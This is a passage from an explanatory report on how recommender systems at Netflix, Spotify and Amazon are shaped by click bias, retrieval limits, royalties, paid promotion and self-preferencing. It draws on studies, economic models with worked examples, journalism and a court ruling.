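| Total clicks | 900 | 450 |

B is the better film for these users, but A gets twice as many clicks. Swapping the films would raise total clicks from 1,350 to 1,650. A model that learns from raw clicks will keep A at the top, and the next round of data will have the same bias. Engineers can correct this by dividing each film's click rate by the share of users who looked at it, which gives 10% for A and 15% for B.

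This correction works only if the model is right. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, tested the model with eye-tracking data from 87 people who chose films on a page resembling Netflix's. The page had ten genre rows in random order, so films in the first row should have been no more appealing on average than those in the sixth. Yet people who looked at the second film in the first row clicked it 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the second film in the sixth row. The gap was similar for the third film, but there was no clear difference for the first, fourth or fifth.

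Kang and colleagues compare this to the extra trust people place in top search results. If such trust cut film B's 15% to 7.5%, B would get 225 clicks, and the usual correction would still rank it below A. The size of the real effect is uncertain because every participant saw the same 30 screens, and better films may have landed in the first row by chance.

The eye-tracking data also cast doubt on whether row labels help people navigate. Participants looked at the top-left film on 90.8% of screens but at the label above it on 25.8%, and they seldom read a label before looking at the films. They may have judged the rows from the pictures, since *Riding the Carousel* (2025), another eye-tracking analysis, found that genre preferences affected browsing even when the rows were in random order. It also found that people favoured the top two rows.

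Randomization is a more reliable remedy. For a small share of its traffic, Netflix selects artwork at random with known probabilities. Suppose one picture has an 80% chance of appearing and another 20%. Of 1,000 members, 800 see the first and 40 of them play the film, while 200 see the second and 20 play it. Dividing each picture's plays by its probability estimates how many plays it would have received if all 1,000 members had seen it. The estimates are 50 for the first and 100 for the second, so the second picture appears twice as effective even though it received half as many plays.

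### How much recommendations change what Netflix members watch

Random variation in Netflix's recommendations also helped Kevin Zielnicki and colleagues separate the effect of a recommendation from people's existing tastes. Their November 2025 paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, analysed 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American users, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. In the model, each user watches one title or nothing each day. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if it appears in one of three areas:

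- the billboard, a single title displayed across the width of the screen
- the "top 25", which are the first five titles in each of the first five rows
- the "top 100", which are the first ten titles in each of the first ten rows

Most engagement is with the top 25 recommendations, and the vast majority is with the top 100, which can hold only 1.4% of the catalogue.

The researchers tested the model in experiments where Netflix showed certain categories of titles more often to eight groups of about a million users each. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

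Simulations with this model produced the engagement losses given earlier for simpler recommender systems, which were 4% with matrix factorization, 12% with the most popular titles and 16% with random recommendations. Engagement means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. The simulations did not change the "Continue Watching" row, so people could still resume a series, which helps explain why even random recommendations did not cause a larger loss. The researchers think the true losses would be larger because members would come to trust the recommendations less. However, the 4% may be too high because they did not tune the matrix factorization system.

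The system's choice of members explains most of the difference in viewing between those who receive a recommendation and an average member who doesn't. Selection accounts for 51.3% of the difference, because the chosen members were already more likely to watch. Targeting accounts for 41.9%, because they respond more strongly to a recommendation. The remaining 6.8% is exposure, the effect of a recommendation on an average member.

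Exposure still has a large effect on an individual title, since it roughly triples the chance that an average member watches it. The following made-up probabilities are consistent with the paper's proportions:

| | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Member the system picks | 1.61% | 3.04% |

The total difference is 2.94 percentage points (3.04 − 0.10), of which selection contributes 1.51 points, exposure 0.20 and targeting 1.23. An operator that promoted this title to everyone for its own reasons could triple the title's viewing among average members. But each place used this way would add only 0.20 points, compared with 1.43 when the system chooses the right member to show it to, so indiscriminate promotion wastes scarce space. Marketplaces that sell prominent places face a similar trade-off.

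Five of the paper's six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. These ties gave them access to data and experiments that outsiders rarely get, but also a reason to welcome results that make the recommender system look valuable. The experimental check supports the model but doesn't directly test the simulated systems, and outsiders would need Netflix's records to repeat the analysis.

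### Why response time forces a short list

In 2015 Netflix had an algorithm that could rank its entire catalogue for each member. This is much harder for a platform with a far larger catalogue. If detailed scoring took a hundredth of a millisecond per item, scoring 7,000 films would take 0.07 seconds, but scoring 100 million videos would take almost 17 minutes. Running many computers in parallel would shorten the wait, but the operator would pay for them at every request. A quick first pass that keeps 1,000 candidates would cut the detailed scoring to a hundredth of a second.

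*Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (2026) proves that the share of users who get the item they want can't exceed the share for whom the first pass, retrieval, puts that item on the short list. If retrieval finds the right item for 60% of users, even a perfect ranking model will fail the other 40%.

Some retrieval methods are especially likely to drop obscure items. Generative recommenders often search a tree of items and keep the branches with the highest total probability. Suppose one branch holds ten items with a probability of 1% each, and another holds a single item with 4%. If the search can keep only one branch, it keeps the first and drops the most probable item.

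Engineers can measure part of this loss. *UniRec* (2026) reports how many of the final ranking model's top ten items were also in an earlier stage's top 50. If the number is seven, a shortlist of 50 from the earlier stage would have excluded the other three.

Items that retrieval drops lack data, just as new items do. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), a study of the feed on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, found that the ranking model overestimated clicks on items with little exposure and could not reliably distinguish the better ones from the worse. A low score for an unseen item is therefore weak evidence that users would reject it. The proposed system gives another chance at retrieval to high-scoring items that did not reach the screen.

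Newer models are loosening these limits. The streaming service Tubi tested a single ranking model with no separate retrieval stage, and *TubiFM* (2026) reports that 99% of requests finished within 200 milliseconds, down from about 500. On a much larger scale, *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes one model that replaced three used for retrieval, preliminary ranking and final ranking. In a live test, sales per user rose by 9.74%, and the same hardware handled 3.2 times as many requests. The test changed the model as well as the number of stages, so it can't show how much of the gain came from items the old system would have dropped.

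In Netflix's live test, *GenPage* also cut response time by 20% compared with the system it replaced and raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24%, one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. To stay within the time limit, Wang and colleagues still had to use a model with about 200 million parameters, although versions with up to 900 million had done better in offline tests. To save time, the model chooses titles one by one only for the first few positions in each row, where members are most likely to look, and fills in the rest in a single step.

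The retrieval limit remained in the live test, because the model could choose only from rows and titles that the existing system had shortlisted. Even so, the mix of titles on members' screens changed in ways Netflix had not intended, including the balance between new and established titles and between films and series. Wang and colleagues suspected that more precise personalization was responsible but had not yet confirmed it.

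## How licence fees and royalties influence music and video recommendations

If a streaming service pays a royalty for each play and the rates differ between songs, it may prefer that subscribers play songs with lower rates, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee whatever they play. In 2014 the online radio company Pandora made a deal with Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, that lowered Pandora's effective royalty rate as it played more of Merlin's music. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) quotes Pandora's statement in a royalty case that it could "steer" towards or away from the music of particular record companies.

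When Pandora tested playing songs more or less often depending on who owned the recordings, it had very little effect on how many hours people listened. Pandora had an interest in reporting this, because a service that can change whose recordings it plays without losing listeners is in a strong position to ask for lower rates. But Pandora's deal with Merlin is good evidence that royalties influenced what it played.

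### Steering towards the cheaper supplier

Bourreau and Gaudin's model has one streaming service and two suppliers, A and B. Each listener has an ideal mix, in which a share *y* of listening comes from A and the rest from B. All values of *y* between 0 and 1 are equally common. The ideal mix is worth *v* to every listener. If the service provides a share ρ from A instead, the value to the listener is

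*v* − *t*(ρ − *y*)²

so *t* measures how sensitive listeners are to bias. The service charges everyone the same subscription price and pays each supplier a royalty in proportion to how much people listen to its music.

Suppose B's royalty is higher than A's by an amount *D*. The service then has a reason to give listeners more of A than they want. The subscription price limits how far it goes, because listeners in the model know how the service recommends music and won't pay more than their mix is worth to them. The service does best by adding *D*/(*D* + 2*t*) to each listener's share of A, up to a maximum of 100%, and charging

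price = *v* − *t*[*D*/(*D* + 2*t*)]²

For example, suppose *v* is £10 a month, *t* is £4, and royalties for a full month of listening are £3 for A and £5 for B. *D* is then £2 and the bias is 2/10, or 0.2, so a listener who wants half of their music from A gets 70% from A. The price falls by 16p to £9.84. Average royalties fall by 36p, from £4.00 to £3.64, so the service gains 20p per listener.

Listeners as a group don't lose in this example. Without the bias, they would pay £10 for a mix worth £10. With it, those who want almost nothing but A pay 16p less for a mix close to their ideal, and the rest break even. But this depends on listeners knowing about the bias. If they didn't, the service could keep charging £10, at least until they noticed that the music suited them less.

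Listeners can also find music for themselves, which limits the bias further. If assembling the ideal mix takes effort worth 9p a month, the service can add at most 0.15 to A's share before listeners would rather search for themselves.

### How the threat of steering lowers royalties

In the full version of the model, the suppliers set their royalties first, knowing how the service will respond. Suppose both charge the same royalty *r*, so each has half of all listening. If one supplier cuts its royalty slightly, it loses half the amount of the cut per listener on its existing listening. But the service then steers more listening to it. For each pound of the cut, its share rises by 1/(2*t*), which brings in *r*/(2*t*) per listener. The cut is worthwhile whenever *r* is greater than *t*.

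Competition therefore brings both royalties down to *t* if *t* is less than *v*. Otherwise, both suppliers charge *v*, the highest royalty the model allows. With the numbers above, each charges £4 and the service keeps £6 per listener. If the service always recommended the ideal mix, neither supplier would lose any listening by charging more, so both would charge £10 and the service would keep nothing.

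So the service's bargaining strength depends on listeners not being too particular. If *t* were £12, a biased mix would annoy them so much that suppliers could ignore the threat.

When both suppliers charge £4, the service has no reason to favour either, and every listener gets their ideal mix. Someone who inspected the recommendations would find no bias, even though the ability to bias them is worth £6 a month per listener to the service. That figure is probably far too high for a real service, because the model leaves out rival services and assumes that suppliers could otherwise take the entire subscription.

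### Why fixed fees remove the incentive

If a service pays a fixed fee for a film or a catalogue of songs, another play costs it nothing, so it can't save money by steering people elsewhere. Both sides can gain from this. In the example with royalties of £3 and £5, the service keeps £6.20 per listener, A receives £2.04 and B receives £1.60. If the service instead pays fixed fees that work out at £2.08 per listener for A and £1.64 for B, it can recommend everyone's ideal mix, charge £10 and keep £6.28.

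Netflix licenses other companies' films and series for a fixed fee and a specific period, according to its annual report for 2025, which Drugov and Jeon (2026) quote in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*. But licences expire, and in their model the prospect of the next negotiation can bring the bias back.

### How later bargaining brings the bias back

In the model, a platform has its own content and can also carry content from one outside supplier. In each of two periods, the two companies agree on a fixed fee, the platform sets its subscription price, and it then recommends one of the two kinds of content to each user. The platform knows which kind suits each user better, but at first the users do not.

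In the model, users' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the platform's own content at 0 and the supplier's at 1. The value of a title to a user falls by τ times the distance between them. Users at the unbiased cut-off *x* get equal value from both kinds of content, and those below it are better off with the platform's own. The cut-off is 0.5 if both kinds are of equal quality, and lower if the supplier's is better. A platform with a bias *b* recommends its own content to everyone up to *x* + *b*, so a negative *b* favours the supplier.

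The platform's bargaining power *a* runs from 0 to 1 and determines its profit in the second period:

profit = *a* × (value users expect from both kinds) + (1 − *a*) × (value users expect from the platform's own content alone)

When the platform makes its first recommendations, users have already paid and the supplier's fee is settled, so biasing them costs the platform nothing in that period. But the recommendations affect what users believe about their own tastes. Someone who is recommended the platform's own series will conclude that such series probably suit them, which affects the next negotiation in two ways.

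The first effect is that the user would now pay more for a service without the supplier, so the platform needs the supplier less. Drugov and Jeon call this the outside-option effect, and it always favours the platform's own content. The second effect concerns how much users expect to enjoy the full service, and it favours whichever content is better on average. A platform with strong bargaining power keeps most of the value of the full service, so it gives more weight to the second effect.

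Users can't observe the bias, but they expect it and trust the recommendations less. The bias settles at the level where one more biased recommendation would gain the platform nothing. For moderate values of *a*, this level is

*b* = *x*[1 − 2*a*(1 − *x*)]/(2*a* − 1) if the bias favours the platform's own content

*b* = (1 − *x*)[1 − 2*a*(1 − *x*)] if it favours the supplier

The bias favours the platform's own content when *a* is below 1/[2(1 − *x*)] and favours the supplier when *a* is above that value. At more extreme values of *a*, the platform recommends the same kind of content to everyone.

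If *x* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8, the platform favours its own content because *a* is below the dividing line of 1. In this case *b* is 0.5 × 0.2/0.6, or about 0.17, and the platform recommends its own content to two-thirds of users, although only half are better off with it.

The two effects cancel out at this level. In the second period the platform gives everyone accurate advice. Users who received the own-content recommendation in the first period then watch titles at an average distance of 0.292 from their tastes, compared with 0.167 for the others. Moving a user into the first group therefore lowers the expected value of the full service by 0.125τ, which multiplied by 0.8 gives a loss of 0.1τ. It also raises the expected value of the platform's own content by 0.5τ, which multiplied by 0.2 gives a gain of 0.1τ.

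If *x* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.9, the supplier's content is better on average and the platform is a stronger bargainer. Because *a* is above the dividing line of about 0.83, the bias favours the supplier. The bias is 0.6 × (1 − 1.08), or about −0.05, so the platform recommends its own content to 35% of users, although 40% would be better off with it.

These results assume that users follow the recommendations. Drugov and Jeon prove that *x* must be below 0.5 and *a* must be below 1/(2 − *x*) for users to ignore advice to watch the platform's own content. The table applies these conditions to both cases and to a third in which users ignore the advice.

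| Cut-off *x* | Bargaining power *a* | Bias *b* | Users who get the own-content recommendation | Do users follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.17 | 67% | Yes, because *x* is not below 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 35% | Yes, because *a* is above 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.56 | 96% | No, because *a* is below 0.625 |

In the third case, the platform recommends its own content to nearly everyone. Users therefore learn very little from the recommendation and choose the supplier's content, which is better on average.

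The bias also hurts the platform. In the first case one user in six gets the wrong recommendation, which lowers the average value of the service by τ/36. Users expect this and pay less, so both companies earn less than they would with honest advice. The platform would like to promise not to bias its recommendations, but users have no way to check. A credible independent audit might solve this problem, so the platform itself could benefit from one.

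Nobody has tested this mechanism on viewing data. The model assumes that users draw careful conclusions from each recommendation, and that the platform can charge people different prices in the second period depending on what it recommended to them in the first. Netflix's members probably don't reason so precisely, and its prices depend on the plan. Still, the model shows that recommendations can be biased even when fees are fixed, and that a bias can favour an outside supplier.

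### Spotify's "Perfect Fit Content"

The most detailed public account of a streaming service favouring cheaper music is *The Ghosts in the Machine* (Harper's Magazine, 2025), for which the journalist Liz Pelly interviewed former Spotify employees and read internal documents and messages. She reported that Spotify's Perfect Fit Content programme supplied inexpensive background music to playlists for activities such as studying, relaxing and sleeping.

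According to Pelly, Spotify presented the programme to its playlist editors in 2017 as a way to become profitable. At the time it was paying about 70% of its revenue to labels and publishers. A few months later, the dashboard where editors monitored plays, skips and saves had a new column showing how much of each playlist consisted of "music commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". Former employees told Pelly that managers at first suggested adding these tracks and later pressed harder.

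By 2023 the team responsible was monitoring several hundred playlists, and more than 150 of them, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz", consisted almost entirely of this music. At least a dozen companies supplied it. The musicians often recorded under invented names, and some received a single payment for each track. A Swedish newspaper found in 2022 that about twenty songwriters were behind more than five hundred "artists".

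Spotify denies encouraging editors to add the music or trying to increase the music's share of listening. In a statement reproduced in MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*, it says that editors choose what "positively resonates" with users and that none of its licensing agreements promise a place on a playlist. It also says that listening to these suppliers' music has remained "consistent, and low" over the past decade.

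Some of these claims are compatible with Pelly's report. Spotify could ask its editors to prefer its suppliers without promising those suppliers anything. Music that fills 150 playlists could be a small part of all listening on Spotify, although the company gives no figure. But Pelly describes messages in which staff analysed the music's growth each quarter and discussed how to increase it, which is hard to reconcile with having no such aim. When Harper's asked why the team tracked these shares, a spokesperson didn't explain, replying that Spotify is "data driven in all that we do".

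The internal phrase "improved margins" is strong evidence that cost was one reason for the programme, but there is less evidence that listeners got worse playlists. Managers argued that people wouldn't notice the difference in background music, and one of Pelly's sources said their attitude was to keep replacing tracks as long as the metrics went up. In Bourreau and Gaudin's terms, *t* is low for someone who is asleep, so a service loses least by steering listeners on a sleep playlist.

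Musicians whose tracks were replaced could lose income whether or not listeners noticed. Some Spotify employees debated in an internal channel whether this was fair, and one asked how many plays the programme was "stealing" from ordinary artists.

Perfect Fit Content mainly concerned playlists that people compiled, whereas the economic models describe software. The editors' dashboard still worked somewhat like a ranking score, because it showed a business measure beside measures of listeners' responses for the editor to weigh. The editors may not have thought of it this way, as one told Pelly that he didn't know where the music came from, only that adding it was important to the company.

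### Discovery Mode

In 2020, Spotify introduced Discovery Mode, which lets artists and labels mark songs as priorities for recommendation. They pay a commission on those songs, which has the same effect as accepting a lower royalty. Spotify says that marking a song makes a recommendation more likely but does not guarantee it, and that the programme does not operate in editorial playlists. According to Harper's Magazine, the app does not show listeners which songs are enrolled.

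Gambato and Sandrini (2025), in *Dance to My Tune! Discovery Mode and Built-in Recommendation Bias*, model a service that carries a small, cheap label and a large one. Listeners either choose their own music, which takes effort, or listen in the background to what the service picks. The service can steer only the background listening, and listeners who dislike its picks choose more for themselves. A label that joins Discovery Mode accepts a lower royalty on the extra listening it receives.

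In the simplest version, steering listeners towards cheaper music is profitable only if the service saves more in royalties than listeners lose in value. Suppose a month of listening costs the service £4 if all the music comes from a small label and £5 if it all comes from a large one. Also suppose listeners lose £2 of value for each full month of listening shifted away from their preferred mix. Shifting a month of listening from the large label to the small one would save the service £1 but lose listeners £2 of value, so the service has no reason to do it. If the small label accepts half its usual royalty on the extra listening, the saving rises to £3 and steering becomes profitable.

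Discovery Mode can therefore create a bias where none existed, even if both labels charge the same, because the discount makes one of them cheaper. If both charged £5 in this example, a half-price offer would save £2.50, still more than the £2 loss.

How far the service steers listeners depends on how easily they can choose their own music instead. Suppose that choosing all their own music would take effort worth £1.20 a month to them. With royalties of £4 and £5, the service adds 30 percentage points to the small label's share of background listening, and people respond by choosing their own music a quarter of the time. Per listener, the small label gains 45p a month, the large label loses about £1.13 and the service gains 15p.

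The small label can also end up worse off. Suppose the large label charges £7, so that the service already favours the small one without Discovery Mode. The service then offers both labels extra listening at a 90% discount. If only the large label accepted, shifting listening to it would save the service £4 and cost 70p, a gain of £3.30. That is more than the £3 the service gains by favouring the small label at full price, so the service would favour the large label instead. The small label therefore has to accept too to keep its advantage, and its income from the extra listening falls from 90p to about 12p.

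With these numbers, the trap works only if the discount is at least about 86%. With a smaller discount, the service would do better by favouring the small label at full price, so the threat would not be credible.

Spotify's Discovery Mode may also be less favourable to labels than the modelled version. The model applies the discount only to listening above what an unbiased system would have provided, whereas Spotify charges its commission on all of a song's streams in the areas where Discovery Mode is active. If the commission were 25%, a song would need a third more plays in those areas to earn the same amount.

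Gambato and Sandrini do not recommend banning such programmes. A promotion that helps people find little-known artists could benefit listeners and small labels. They are more concerned about established stars using such promotions, and about large labels buying up independent artists, since it is harder for the service to steer people away from a larger catalogue.

### Which labels do Spotify's playlists favour?

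If Spotify steered listeners towards music that costs it less, its playlists might favour small labels over the three major ones. Drugov and Jeon cite a study by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), which found that Spotify's playlists were biased towards independent labels. The study also found that Spotify's own playlists had 90% of the followers of the top 1,000 public playlists, so a bias in them could affect a lot of listening. Gambato and Sandrini cite later research that also found a bias against the major labels, and they believe the bias began before Discovery Mode.

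If independent labels accept lower royalties, the bias towards them fits the cost explanation, but it could have other causes. Editors may like independent music or want to help listeners discover artists they don't know. Spotify may also want to depend less on the major labels, which controlled about 70% of the market for recorded music when Spotify launched. That would resemble the outside-option effect in Drugov and Jeon's model, although Spotify doesn't own the favoured music. Any finding of bias also depends on how researchers define an unbiased playlist, a difficulty that outcome tests try to address.

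There is also anecdotal evidence of bias towards major labels. When Drake released the album *Scorpion* in 2018, Spotify put the Canadian rapper's songs on many playlists where they seemed out of place, including one for the best British artists. Gambato and Sandrini mention the complaints that followed. This episode doesn't contradict the study, because a service can favour independent labels in general and still promote a particular release by a major-label star.

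### Has Spotify stated the objective?

Spotify's page about recommendations names "the cost of content" as a possible influence, so cost is a partly stated objective. But the page doesn't specify how often cost matters, how much weight it has, or whether it affected the choice of the song now playing. Listeners therefore can't know whether the label accepted a lower royalty for that song.

Editorial playlists are harder to classify. The page counts them among Spotify's recommendations, so its general sentence about cost covers them. But it also says that editors choose "with the best listener experiences in mind", and its only example of commercial influence is Discovery Mode, which doesn't apply to their playlists. A reader would reasonably conclude that cost plays no part in editorial playlists. If Pelly's account is right, cost was effectively an unstated objective for those playlists.

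Labelling each promoted song would solve most of the disclosure problem with Discovery Mode. Spotify knows which songs are enrolled because it charges commission on them. Labelling every song whose royalty cost had affected its position would be harder, since that could include much of the catalogue.

### The Capolongo lawsuit

In November 2025 Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, sued the company in federal court in New York. She said she had long preferred music outside the mainstream and had subscribed for recommendations based on her own tastes. She alleged that Spotify instead kept recommending major-label artists such as Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber because of "undisclosed pay-for-play arrangements and hidden commercial incentives". She called this a modern form of payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play records. Her claims included deceptive practices and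 false advertising, and she wanted to represent Spotify users nationwide.

In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge John Koeltl (2026) ruled on 30 April 2026 that Capolongo had to take her claims to private arbitration, without deciding whether they were true. His reason was that she had accepted Spotify's terms of use when she signed up and again by continuing to use the service after updates. He dismissed the class claims with prejudice, meaning she can't bring them again, and paused the rest of the case until the arbitration ends.

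Capolongo objected that starting the arbitration would cost $215, when her own damages would be roughly $5 to $21. Koeltl answered that filing a case in that court costs more ($405) and that the arbitrator can order the losing side to pay all the costs. He also observed that her real complaint was that her individual damages gave her too little incentive to continue, and that the Supreme Court has allowed agreements that rule out class actions.

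The ruling makes the public less likely to learn how Spotify's commercial arrangements affect its recommendations. A class action might have forced the company to produce documents and explain them in open court. An arbitrator can also order Spotify to hand over documents, but the process is private and few people would pursue it for $21. Spotify's terms of use contain both the arbitration clause and the statement that commercial considerations may influence what users see.

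Government investigators don't face the same obstacle. Legal Newsline reported that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had begun investigating whether Spotify and other companies accept bribes to promote certain artists. Spotify has called Capolongo's case "nonsense".

The allegations are also hard to reconcile with the research on playlists, which found a bias against major labels. They could still be true of Capolongo's recommendations, because personalized sessions differ from editorial playlists and major labels can pay for promotion too. A simpler explanation is that recommender systems tend to favour popular artists because they have the most listening data.

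### Does Netflix favour its own titles?

Many people assume that Netflix promotes its own productions at the expense of licensed ones. Drugov and Jeon write that Netflix is "known for" actively promoting its own productions, but they cite no source. Bourreau and Gaudin mention the suspicion that Netflix recommended *House of Cards* to most subscribers, whatever they had watched before. In the 2013 newspaper article they quote, the writer only asks whether the company's algorithms might favour its own work.

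There is better evidence that Netflix once let costs influence its recommendations. When it rented DVDs by post, its system screened out films that were out of stock. According to a Harvard Business School case study cited by Bourreau and Gaudin, this saved money by moving demand from new releases to discs the company had already bought. Screening out these films also spared members a wait.

Netflix has less reason to steer viewers towards cheaper titles now that it streams films and series for fixed fees. It has also already paid for its own productions, so an extra hour of viewing costs it about the same whether the title is licensed or its own. In Bourreau and Gaudin's model, a service that owns one of its suppliers always favours that supplier, but only because it still pays the other one a royalty for each use, so the result doesn't apply to Netflix's fixed-fee licences.

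Netflix could have other reasons to favour its own titles. Drugov and Jeon's model suggests that Netflix can more easily refuse a studio's price at licence renewal when members are happy with its own series. Members also can't usually watch those series elsewhere, so a member who becomes attached to one has a reason to keep subscribing. The experimental homepage model that favours "business-critical" rows and titles shows that Netflix has considered giving commercial priorities a direct role, but Netflix has not said that these titles are its own productions.

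Counting Netflix's own titles on the homepage would not show whether licence fees influence its recommendations. In 2016 the company was planning to fill half of its catalogue with its own productions, and if it succeeded, even a random selection would be about half Netflix titles. Many members are also likely to want to watch new and heavily advertised series.

A more informative test would follow licensed titles over time. If bargaining affects recommendations, Netflix should treat a studio's titles differently when it expects to negotiate with that studio again than when it doesn't, even if members like the titles equally well. Netflix has the records to make this comparison, but outsiders would need to know when each licence expires and which ones the company planned to renew.

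## Paid placement and own products in online marketplaces

An online marketplace earns something on every sale, while a streaming service collects the same subscription whatever people play. The marketplace can also charge sellers for a good position, and it may compete with them by selling its own products. All of this can affect the order in which shoppers see items.

### What makes up a results page

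When someone searches a marketplace for a phone cable, several systems fill what looks like one list. A ranking model orders the organic results, and sellers can't buy positions among them. An auction fills other places with advertisements marked "Sponsored", and carousels with titles such as "Highly Rated" add more suggestions.

Amazon also chooses between sellers on the product's own page. When many sellers offer the same cable, it picks one of them, the featured offer, to supply customers who press "Add to Cart" or "Buy Now". Sellers call this part of the page the Buy Box. Nearly 98% of purchases on Amazon go through it, according to the court complaint described in GeekWire's *FTC vs Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos alleged role*. As a result, most sellers of a cable can sell almost none even when it comes first in search.

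Independent sellers offered more than 80% of the different items on Amazon in 2020. Amazon also buys other companies' products wholesale and resells them, and it owns brands such as Amazon Basics. It could therefore favour itself by ranking its brands higher in search, or by making its own offer of another company's product the featured one.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded what shoppers saw by having frequent Amazon customers in the United States install a browser extension in 2022, typically for six weeks. The average search returned 76 results. In 72% of searches people never went past the first page, and they saw only about half of the products on a full page, so a difference of a few places can decide whether a shopper sees a product.

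### An auction with three bidders

In a position auction, sellers state the most they would pay for a click, and the marketplace combines each bid with a prediction of how shoppers will respond. Amazon says hundreds of thousands of ads may compete for a single search. It removes the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then scores those on relevance and bid.

A simple score multiplies the bid by the chance of a click. Suppose three cables compete for one place:

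| Cable | Chance of a click | Bid per click | Score (cents per showing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | $0.50 | 3.0 |
| B | 4% | $1.00 | 4.0 |
| C | 2% | $1.20 | 2.4 |

B wins, although shoppers are one and a half times as likely to click on A. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the next ad. B needs a score of 3.0 to match A. With a 4% chance of a click, that takes a bid of $0.75, so B pays about $0.75 per click.

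One seller can outbid another because its price is further above its cost, even if its cable is no better. If one click in ten leads to a sale, a click is worth $0.50 to a seller who makes $5 per sale on cable A and $1.00 to a seller who makes $10 per sale on cable B.

Amazon says that about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that the average winner's bid ranked about 128th. Relevance clearly matters a lot, but these figures don't show that the most relevant ad wins. In the example, C loses despite having the highest bid, but B beats a more relevant cable because of its bid.

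### Three commercial aims and what they predict

Franck and Peitz distinguish three aims a platform can have: selling placement, earning money from other companies' sales, and earning money from its own offers. Retailers that resell goods have the related aim of selling more of whatever has the highest margin. These aims can overlap, but they imply different orderings.

| Aim | What moves a product up | What an outsider might look for |
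|---|---|---|
| Selling position | A higher bid | The product drops when the seller stops paying |
| Earning more per sale | A higher commission or margin | The product moves when the commission changes |
| Favouring own products | The platform's ownership of the brand or offer | The product outranks equally good rivals that earn the platform just as much |

A platform can earn less per sale by favouring its own products. Farronato and colleagues recorded searches on Amazon, and in those where Amazon brands appeared, those brands cost about $26 on average and other products about $38. If Amazon took a 15% commission, it would earn about $5.70 on the average rival product, before other fees. It would need a margin of about 22% on its own average product to earn as much. A marketplace that ranked products only by earnings per sale might therefore sometimes put a rival's more expensive product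 first.

A commission can also bias a ranking towards expensive goods without favouring any particular seller. Suppose a $10 cable is worth $18 to a buyer and a $20 cable is worth $27. The buyer gains $8 from the cheaper cable and $7 from the more expensive one, so an independent adviser would recommend the cheaper one. If the platform adds its 15% commission to the buyer's gain, the scores become $9.50 and $10.00, and the more expensive cable ranks first. In the scoring rule that Franck and Peitz use, value minus α times price, the commission has lowered α from 1 to 0.85. An outsider would see only that the ranking gives slightly too little weight to price.

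Sellers also change their prices in response to ranking rules. Zhang models a platform that scores products on quality and price, and finds that sellers' combined profit is highest when the ranking rewards quality and ignores price. The outcome that is best for buyers leaves sellers with no profit. A marketplace that takes a share of what sellers earn therefore has some reason to leave price out of its ranking, although it also needs buyers to return.

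### Where Amazon's own brands rank

Farronato and colleagues tested whether Amazon favours its own brands in search. Their data covered 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 people. They estimated an equation of this form:

rank = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + effects of other characteristics + a constant for each search

Rank 1 is the top of the page, so a negative α means Amazon brands appear higher than other products in the same search. The other characteristics include price, customer ratings, delivery, stock and how closely the product's title matches the search. Sellers pay for sponsorship to move up the page, so its effect is a benchmark for α.

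| Comparison | Places gained by Amazon brands | Places gained by sponsored products |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same search, no other adjustment | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Adjusted for other characteristics | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Adjusted, without carousels | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Adjusted, only searches with an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 |

After the adjustments, the advantage for Amazon brands was roughly 30% to 60% of the advantage for sponsored products. The main estimate of 3.8 places has a margin of error of about two places. Amazon brands were also 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the top ten, compared with 9.8 points for sponsored products.

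Part of the raw advantage arises because Amazon brands tend to have low prices and many good reviews. Adjusting for such factors removed more than a third of the advantage. The researchers also tested whether shoppers' preference for familiar names could explain it. They marked products from 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, and found no clear advantage for them, which makes this explanation less likely.

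Farronato and colleagues could not rule out differences in how often people click on or buy each product, because only Amazon has those records. If shoppers who see an Amazon Basics cable buy it unusually often, a ranking designed purely to help shoppers would move it up. Adjusting for reviews could also hide some favouritism. If Amazon had promoted its brands in the past, they would have sold more and collected more reviews, and the equation would then attribute some of their higher ranking to those reviews instead of to favouritism.

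The study also does not cover which products Amazon leaves out of the results. Amazon brands made up only 1.3% of all results, and four-fifths of searches returned no Amazon brands.

Waldfogel (2024) raises the same problem of unobserved characteristics and warns that such comparisons may not be convincing evidence of bias. Changes over time can help address this problem. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, also by Waldfogel, covers more than 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's products ranked 24 places better on average after adjustment for only a few basic characteristics, and this advantage was large compared with those of 142 other popular brands.

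The advantage had been about 30 places, but it shrank shortly after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, which made it subject to a ban on self-preferencing. Product quality rarely changes so suddenly, so this looks like a business decision. Amazon may not have changed its ranking formula, though, because its products began disappearing from search results in 2023, according to May (2025) in *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says*. American regulators sued Amazon the same month as the EU designation, so it is unclear from the timing which government Amazon was responding to, if either.

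Findings also depend on the measure used. Research on the visibility of offers across the whole of Amazon, rather than in particular searches, has found almost no evidence of self-preferencing.

### The case for own brands and advertising

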